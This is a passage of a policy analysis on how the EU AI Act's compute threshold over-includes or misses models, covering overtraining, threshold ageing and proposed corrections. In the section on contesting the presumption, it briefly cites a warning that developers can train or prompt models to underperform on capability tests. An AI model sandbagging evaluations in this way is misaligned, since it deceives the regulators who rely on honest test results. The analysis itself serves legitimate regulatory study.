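The methods give opposite results for the two mid-sized models. The loss formula implies that Meta and Alibaba's Qwen team used almost twice as much compute as they needed, but the models score like ones trained with two or three times as much as they used. Their test scores would put both above 10^25 FLOP. The gap was larger for DeepSeek-V2, a mixture-of-experts model. Its developer used 10^24 FLOP, but its scores implied 4.6 × 10^24.

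This doesn't refute the loss formula, which compares a model with a compute-optimal one trained on text of the same quality. Epoch AI compares it with other real models, many of which are also overtrained or had worse data. An average error of 2.2 could also account for most of the gap for Qwen2.5 72B. But loss alone may not be enough to show that a model is over-included, because good data can more than make up for the compute that overtraining wastes.

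### How many models inflated counts could explain

A limit on the amount of training text also limits the number of models that overtraining can misplace. With the earlier maximum of 36 trillion tokens, the loss formula shows how high a count can be while the equivalent compute is still below the threshold:

| Threshold (FLOP) | Counts at which overtraining could explain inclusion | Known models above the threshold | Models in that range |
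|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 10^23 to 1.3 × 10^24 | At least 324 | Perhaps two thirds |
| 10^25 | 10^25 to 2.2 × 10^25 | 33 | 11 |
| 10^26 | 10^26 to 1.2 × 10^26 | 2 | None |

These are ceilings. A model in the range is over-included only if its developer trained it on enough text, and most developers probably didn't.

Private synthetic data doesn't count toward the 10^23 threshold, so overtraining is the main reason models exceed it without matching capability. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models likely to be above this threshold in May 2025, and only 156 of them were prominent enough for its list of notable models. According to the loss formula, a dense model with fewer than about 4.3 billion parameters can't reach an equivalent compute of 10^23 however much text it is trained on, so any such model above the threshold is there because of overtraining. Llama 3 8B's equivalent compute is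 just above the threshold.

The two-thirds estimate comes from Kumar and Manning, whose historical data include 54 notable models above 10^23 at the end of 2023, 19 of them above 10^24. The other 35, about two thirds of the total, are in roughly the right range. Applying that share to 324 models gives a ceiling of about 210. The true number is certainly lower, since the range includes larger models trained on ordinary amounts of text.

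Whether those models are over-included depends on the standard. The billion-parameter model that the Commission had in mind has an equivalent compute of only about 3.7 × 10^21 FLOP. Even with 36 trillion tokens of training text, a model needs about 950 million parameters to match that. By this more lenient standard, Model E is well above the threshold, and only models with fewer than about a billion parameters fall below it.

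At the 10^25 threshold, the 11 models in the range have the lowest estimates on Epoch AI's list. They include GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10^25, which would need around 34 trillion training tokens to be over-included, a hardly plausible number for a model released in early 2023. If training data is limited to 15.6 trillion tokens, the amount used for Llama 3.1 405B, overtraining could explain inclusion only up to about 1.35 × 10^25. Six models fall below that level: Aramco Metabrain AI, GLM-4, Inflection-2, Inflection-2.5, Mistral Large and Pangu Ultra. All six have estimates of 1.2 × 10^25 or less, which puts them within the 30% margin too, so nobody can separate the effect of overtraining from ordinary uncertainty about their compute.

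Uncertainty in the formula could widen the range, and so could larger datasets. If developers had 100 trillion usable tokens, overtraining could explain counts up to 4.6 × 10^25.

Private synthetic data could add models that Epoch AI's list leaves out. Qwen2.5 72B would cross the threshold if its developer had used another 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP to generate data. That is 27% of its training compute, slightly more than phi-4's unusually high share of about 25%. If every developer used about 25%, models with training compute between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP would move above the threshold. That might be about five models by the end of 2026, assuming models are as densely spaced in this range as Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies they are just above the threshold. An extreme case like the hypothetical 8-billion-parameter model described earlier would cross with much less training compute,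 but no known model has done so.

Inherited weights probably add few models to the regulated total, even though they produce the highest inflation factors. A developer's own pruned or merged versions usually count as the same model as the original, and an outside company that prunes a large model normally uses less than the limit of one third of the original's compute. Merges of separately trained models would be the exceptions, but nobody appears to have counted them.

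Neither of the two models known to be above the 10^26 threshold has a published parameter count and token count. Both central compute estimates are above the narrow range in which overtraining could matter, but the Claude Opus 4 estimate is so uncertain that the true figure could be anywhere near the threshold. If Kumar and Manning's median estimate of 24 models by the end of 2026 is right and those models are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, at most about two would be in that range. In South Korea, a model above 10^26 falls under the rules only if it also meets a state-of-the-art test and a severity test, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

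### An ageing threshold catches more models

The other explanation for over-inclusion is that the leading models have advanced while the EU threshold has stayed at 10^25. There is no agreed test for whether a model still matches the most advanced ones. One study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining scores on several standard tests and comparing the result with that of a reference model, but the regulator would have to choose the reference model. For now, there are several rough ways to count outdated models.

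One way to estimate this is to compare each model's training compute with that of the largest known run, Grok-3. Of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list with a compute figure, 19 used less than a tenth of Grok-3's compute. But this measure exaggerates the problem, because the largest models aren't always the best. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the 19, is an example.

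Counting the models that have successors is a way to measure how many have fallen behind without relying on compute. About half of the 33 models, including Grok-2, Mistral Large and Claude 3 Opus, have a newer version from the same developer on the same list. Some of the older versions were still close to the frontier in mid-2025, but GPT-4 and Inflection-2 clearly weren't.

Erben and colleagues suggest that a threshold works best when it identifies the 10 to 20 most advanced models. By that standard, the 10^25 threshold already covered 13 to 23 too many models in mid-2025. They favour raising it, partly because they argue that it includes previous-generation models that probably pose no systemic risk.

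All of these measures give higher numbers than the six models that overtraining could plausibly explain. The difference grows over time. Kumar and Manning also forecast how many models released each year will have at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date, and their median stays between 14 and 16. The number of new models above 10^25 keeps rising:

| Year | New models above 10^25 | Of these, below a tenth of the largest run | At most explained by overtraining |
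|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 22 | 8 | 5 |
| 2026 | 32 | 17 | 5 |
| 2027 | 40 | 24 | 6 |
| 2028 | 48 | 33 | 5 |

The last column assumes that every developer trains on 36 trillion tokens and that models are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale between 10^25 and 10^26. On Epoch AI's list, models cluster closer to the threshold, and accounting for this would raise the column's figures by about 40%. Subtracting one median from another also gives only an approximate result. Still, ageing would account for about three times as many models as overtraining in 2026 and about six times as many in 2028. These ratios would be somewhat lower with the clustering.

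An up-to-date threshold would anyway exclude almost every model that overtraining could wrongly put above 10^25 FLOP. Those models used between 10^25 and 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a twentieth of the 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok-3.

The political complaints have also been about the threshold's age. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that people saw the existing one as outdated because AI had advanced so quickly.

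### Capable models that the count misses

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 paper on outside inspections of AI companies, defines a false positive as an audit that is unduly burdensome for the real risk, and a false negative as a dangerous company or system that gets too little scrutiny. The paper gives pre-training compute as an example of a measure that went wrong. Correcting inflated compute counts reduces only the false positives.

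Epoch AI and its co-authors from Google DeepMind argue that false negatives are becoming more common. When legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training took 90% to 99% of training compute, and more pre-training reliably produced a better model. Developers now rely much more on methods that add a lot of capability per operation or that happen outside the counted run. Methods outside the counted run include training a strong teacher for distillation and training reward models, both of which the EU exempts.

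Reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through problems in steps, counts in full toward regulatory thresholds but gets too little weight relative to the capability it adds. The jump from GPT-4o to o1-high described earlier was even larger on hard competition mathematics problems, from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI thinks using the same small amount of compute for more pre-training would have changed almost nothing.

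Some newer work is hard to classify. The developer of Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, had other models write whole practice environments for it, including tools, tasks and marking schemes. A rule written for synthetic text doesn't clearly cover these environments. After release, customers also give models access to web search or code, which makes the models more capable without adding to their counted training compute.

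GPT-5 is the clearest case of a better model trained with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train it than GPT-4.5, yet it outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. Reasoning methods developed around September 2024 let developers cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on older post-training methods gives the same result as spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on the newer methods.

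If the same ratio applied to GPT-4.5's estimated 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, an equally good model would need only about 7 × 10^24 and would stay below the EU threshold. The tenfold figure is Epoch AI's rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between tests. GPT-5 itself may well be above 10^25, but smaller reasoning models probably aren't. Epoch AI thinks o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are all likely below 10^25 because of their size. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B have test scores that imply more than 10^25, which brings the number of candidates for the opposite error, capable models that fall below the threshold, to five. Overtraining could plausibly explain about as many models above it. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but it would have to identify the model by other means.

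GPT-5 also casts doubt on part of the list of 33, because it weakens the inference that a better model from a company with more chips must have taken a lot of compute. Epoch AI relied partly on that inference when it included GPT-4.1, which performed better than GPT-4.5.

Erben and colleagues warned that compute thresholds would stop working if developers kept improving existing base models with small amounts of post-training. They argued that lowering the threshold wouldn't help because it would also cover many weaker models. At the time, they saw no sign of this happening. GPT-5, released later in 2025, looks like a partial example, but Epoch AI expected the effect to be temporary. OpenAI had little time before release and couldn't yet apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Reasoning training was also growing about tenfold every few months from a small base, and once it makes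 up most of a model's training compute, tripling it nearly triples the total. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to take more training compute than GPT-4.5.

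## Ways to correct the count or the classification

The AI Act already lets a provider correct for a misleading count by arguing that its model isn't among the most advanced. Proposals for other corrections include raising the threshold, counting compute differently and adding another test. Each correction addresses only some of the practices that inflate a count, and most could also exempt a model that needs scrutiny.

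### Contesting the presumption

Under Article 52, the provider first estimates the model's cumulative compute, before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining its method. With the notification, it can submit arguments that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk.

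A provider whose compute count is inflated would argue that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones. It can also concede that the model matches them but argue that it still poses no systemic risk. The Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason, because it considers that a model that needs them still carries the risk.

The provider has to supply the evidence. The Commission expects benchmark results, which can be forecasts from scaling analyses if the model doesn't exist yet. It also strongly advises providers to describe the model's design, its number of parameters and training examples, how they selected the data, and which tools the model will use. The Commission then assesses whether the arguments are supported well enough for "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. If it intends to reject them, it sends the provider a draft decision, and the provider can see the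 file and respond.

The systemic-risk duties apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments, and the guidelines set no deadline for a decision. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later on other grounds.

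In principle this corrects every kind of inflation, because the question is what the model can do. But the Commission also considers how far the count exceeds the threshold, so the inflated count still serves as evidence. Huawei would have little excess to explain for Pangu Ultra, which is about 10% above the threshold. The 8-billion-parameter model pruned from Llama 3.1 405B would have a count nearly four times the threshold, although its provider could far more easily show that the model is weak.

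Timing is a bigger problem, because a provider that must notify before training also has to argue its case before it has a model to test. Erben and colleagues suggest that it could compare the planned model with similar existing ones. Forecasts could also help, although Gadre and colleagues tested theirs only on small overtrained models. Once a model exists, its provider has an interest in low scores, and Erben and colleagues warn that developers can train or prompt a model to underperform.

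A model that was at the frontier when its provider notified the Commission can also fall behind later. If the Commission designated the model itself, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. The guidelines describe no such reassessment for a model classified under the compute presumption.

It is unclear whether any provider has tried to contest a classification. The AI Office first used its investigatory powers on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, but its requests were about safety and training data, so they give little indication of how it would judge a contested classification. If a provider corrects its own count and doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the company. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026)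 in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

### Raising or indexing the threshold

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. Reviewers would consider how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved, and whether developers now need less compute for the same capability. Elsewhere in the study, they lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, which could react faster to a breakthrough but would leave developers less sure which rule will apply when they finish training.

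Raising the threshold to 10^26 would exclude every known model that could be above the current threshold because of overtraining. It would also have covered only two known models in mid-2025, or perhaps ten if all the models without a compute estimate were above it. Erben and colleagues want to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts of 7 models above 10^26 by the end of 2025 and 24 by the end of 2026 suggest that the new threshold would cover 10 to 20 models for part of 2026 and more than 20 after that. If training compute at the frontier keeps growing four- to five-fold a year, as Erben and colleagues expect, a tenfold increase in the threshold would offset 17 to 20 months of growth.

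Indexing the threshold would avoid repeated decisions about where to set it. One version sets the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. In mid-2025, that threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list that have a compute figure, six would have stayed above it.

The index has its own weaknesses. If the leading developer's count is inflated by 30%, everyone's threshold is 30% too high. Erben and colleagues add that leading companies could time their disclosures to move the index, and that other developers would struggle to plan. They suggest publishing the expected range of future thresholds, since a training run typically takes two to six months.

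Raising the threshold also exempts capable models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and does not correct the count. A small model pruned from Grok-3 would still be assigned Grok-3's 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which exceeds even the proposed threshold.

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which doesn't require a new law. In July 2025 Bertuzzi reported that the Commission would brief EU governments on its plans in September and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of digital rules. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision and a mechanism for rebutting a classification.

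LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from February that lists a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. Bertuzzi reported that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update. According to the National Law Review, the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that postponed other parts of the AI Act, left the duties for general-purpose models on their original timetable. The Commission appears to have made no decision on the threshold as of early October 2026.

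### Using equivalent compute

A regulator could also keep the threshold and compare it with each model's equivalent compute. The overtrained model with 46 billion parameters would then count as 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^25, and would no longer be covered. The two other sets of coefficients discussed earlier give about 6.5 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^24. The model falls below the threshold with all three sets, although the highest figure is more than four times the lowest.

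The results no longer agree for a larger model. One with 93 billion parameters, trained on the same 36 trillion tokens, has a raw count of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The corrected formula gives an equivalent of 8.7 × 10^24, which would exempt the model. The original coefficients from Hoffmann and colleagues give 1.6 × 10^25, which would not. Someone therefore has to choose the formula, and that choice determines whether the model is exempt.

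The provider knows its data best and could fit a formula to its own small runs. But it could also try several fits and submit the most favourable one. A regulator could publish one formula for everyone, but it would fit some developers' data poorly.

Checking the formula with small models is cheap. A series of small runs like the one by Gadre and colleagues, using 300 times less compute than a model at the threshold, would cost around $23,000 in chip time at Heim and Koessler's optimistic price. But small runs can't show whether the formula still holds at the frontier, and Erben and colleagues consider experiments at that scale prohibitively expensive. They ask whether the enforcement authorities could fund their own targeted ablations.

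The regulator also needs to check the reported parameter and token counts, because hardware records can confirm roughly how many operations a run took but not how the developer divided them between model size and data. Suppose a provider trains a compute-optimal model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP but falsely reports 56 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens. The total still matches the records, but the calculated equivalent compute drops to 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Anyone can count the parameters of an open model, but the regulator would need internal documents or access to the model to check a closed one.

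A formula based on size and data also leaves out reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero would get the same figure as the model it started from, despite its much better reasoning. Measuring the loss directly would at least account for the effects of pruning or merging, but this is only possible after training, and the regulator would have to keep the test text secret so that no one could train on it.

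Adopting equivalent compute as the legal measure would probably require a delegated act or an amendment, since Article 51(2) refers to the amount of computation used. A provider could use it as evidence in a contested case without any change to the law. The Commission already asks for the number of parameters and training examples and accepts scaling analyses. The provider could submit results under several formulas to show that its conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of formula.

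### Weighting the stages of training

Another option is to multiply the compute in each stage by a weight that reflects how much it usually adds. Generating synthetic data might get a weight of one tenth, and reinforcement learning a weight above one. The table applies the first of these weights to four cases from earlier sections and compares the result with equivalent compute:

| Model | EU count (FLOP) | Equivalent compute (FLOP) | Count with synthetic data at one tenth (FLOP) |
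|---|---|---|---|
| 46 billion parameters, overtrained | 1.0 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 8 billion parameters, nine tenths of its synthetic data discarded | 1.65 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| Two separate runs, merged | 1.2 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^24, if merging cuts reducible loss by 5% | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 8 billion parameters, pruned from Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | At most 3.3 × 10^23, if the loss formula applies | 3.8 × 10^25 |

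The weight corrects only the second case. In the others, all the excess comes from pre-training, and a weight for the whole stage can't separate useful pre-training from the last few trillion tokens of an overtrained model. The discount would also apply to a developer that generates 100 proofs and keeps the only good one, although that proof may be worth the compute.

The right weight for reinforcement learning is even less certain. If a stage that used 20% as much compute as pre-training had the 5-fold to 20-fold effect that Heim and Koessler cite for post-training enhancements, its weight would have to be between 20 and 95. A model with 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 2 × 10^23 of reinforcement learning would then count as between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes the threshold. Developers also improve their methods faster than a regulator could revise a table of weights.

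### Itemised reports

The report that Casper and colleagues propose shows where the compute went, but it doesn't correct the total. An EU notification contains only one figure and a description of the method. For the earlier example model with a count of 1.1 × 10^25, a breakdown would show that 2 × 10^24 came from private synthetic data and that the model would otherwise be below the threshold. The Commission could then ask how much of that data the developer had discarded.

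A regulator could adopt the report without Casper and colleagues' very wide count, since that count would make over-inclusion worse. Developers would list failed runs, teacher models and recomputation on separate lines, and the regulator would decide which lines to add up. Over time the regulator would also learn which practices are growing, which outsiders now have to infer from a few open projects.

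The main burden is record-keeping. When several processes share a chip, its logs don't show how much compute each one used. Erben and colleagues warn that a developer might therefore have to run some work on separate hardware, which can slow communication between chips. To make estimates easier, Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators publish acceptable methods, error margins and templates.

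The new risk is that developers assign compute to whichever line of the report the regulator leaves out. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between the two standard estimates as evidence of non-compliance. That check might catch an invented total, but it wouldn't catch a developer that moved 20% of its compute from one line to another. Cloud companies could confirm how long a customer used their chips, but about 75% of data centres are outside Europe and EU law may not reach them. An auditor would probably have to compare the report with the developer's internal job records.

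### Adding a test of capability

Adding a capability test to a compute threshold reduces over-inclusion only if a model must meet both to be covered, as under South Korea's rules, described earlier. If meeting either one is enough, the rule covers more models.

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it finds that the model matches the leading ones in capability or impact. It can do this on its own initiative or when its scientific panel raises an alert. Designation doesn't exempt an overtrained model above the threshold. It makes a higher threshold safer, because the Commission can still add a capable model that falls below the new figure. But according to LexisNexis, the internal note that made the threshold review a priority lowered the priority of work on the systemic-risk criteria.

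Requiring a capability test in addition to the compute threshold would correct all the inflated cases, whatever their cause. Erben and colleagues suggest combining scores from varied benchmarks into one, so that the result depends less on any single test. They also warn that results change with prompt wording, and that a low score may only show that the evaluator failed to draw out an ability. The main danger is then wrongly exempting a capable model, particularly if the provider runs the tests itself.

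Independent testing requires staff, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit has 36 people. If Kumar and Manning's median estimate of 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026 is right, each person would have about two models to assess. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that advanced models are becoming harder to evaluate and that good evaluations need expertise and enough time.

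### Revenue conditions

California's law combines a compute threshold with a test of company size. Its heaviest duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to frontier model developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's amended law has a similar condition.

This condition removes inflated cases only when the developer is small. A non-profit that trains an open model or a start-up that discards most of its synthetic data would escape the heaviest duties, but a large technology company that does the same would not. At 10^26 FLOP the condition probably exempts few companies, because even at Heim and Koessler's optimistic price the chips for one run would cost about $70 million.

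A similar revenue condition in the EU would probably remove four of the six models with the lowest estimates above 10^25. Those four, GLM-4, Mistral Large and Inflection's two models, came from start-ups that were probably well below $500 million in revenue at the time. Aramco's model and Pangu Ultra would remain because their developers are far too large to benefit, even though Pangu Ultra is the clearest case of overtraining among the six.

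Revenue indicates how much regulation a company can afford, but it is only an indirect measure of what its model can do. If duties depend on revenue, a new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no products could train a leading model and avoid them. A company can also become subject to them because its sales of unrelated products have grown.

A threshold based on training cost would still count unproductive operations, since they also cost money. Erben and colleagues estimate that compute becomes about 1.35 times cheaper each year, so a fixed sum would buy about 2.5 times as much after three years. The amount of compute allowed under a fixed cost threshold would therefore rise automatically, but much more slowly than frontier training compute. Casper and colleagues would apply the rules to models that exceed either a cost or a compute threshold, which covers more models than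 using one threshold alone.

### When a simple count is worth some errors

Defenders of a plain count can reply that most of these corrections come too late. A capability test needs a finished model, but someone can steal a model's parameters while it is still training. A developer can calculate the plain count, 6 × P × D, from its plans, and a regulator can check the result without understanding every technique involved. On this view, it is reasonable to cover a few weaker models in order to know about the dangerous ones in advance.

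The reply is strong for early notification and for security during training, because no later test can replace them. It is weaker for duties that begin once the model exists. Erben and colleagues propose a first notification a few weeks before training, a fuller one afterwards and another when the model is final. A regulator could require security and the lighter duties from the first notification, then use the capability evidence in the later notifications to decide whether the other duties should apply. A provider with an overtrained model would still have to protect it during training but could avoid months of risk assessment.

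The harm from an error also depends on what the regulator does with the list. According to TVN24, the Commission sent its first safety questions to about 10 companies with the most advanced models. If it keeps focusing on those companies, a provider listed in error may hear little from it. But that provider still has to meet every legal duty, and the Commission's priorities could change.

When the inflation is small, a simple count is clearly better than a corrected one. Repeating a few percent of training steps after hardware failures is well within the Commission's 30% margin, so correcting for it would add paperwork without making the classification more reliable. Simplicity doesn't justify keeping an outdated threshold, because comparing a count with 10^26 is as simple as comparing it with 10^25.

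It also fits the EU's cumulative count less well than it fits a count of planned pre-training. Before training, a developer may not know how many attempts reinforcement learning will need, how much synthetic data the developer will discard, or whether two runs will be merged at the end.
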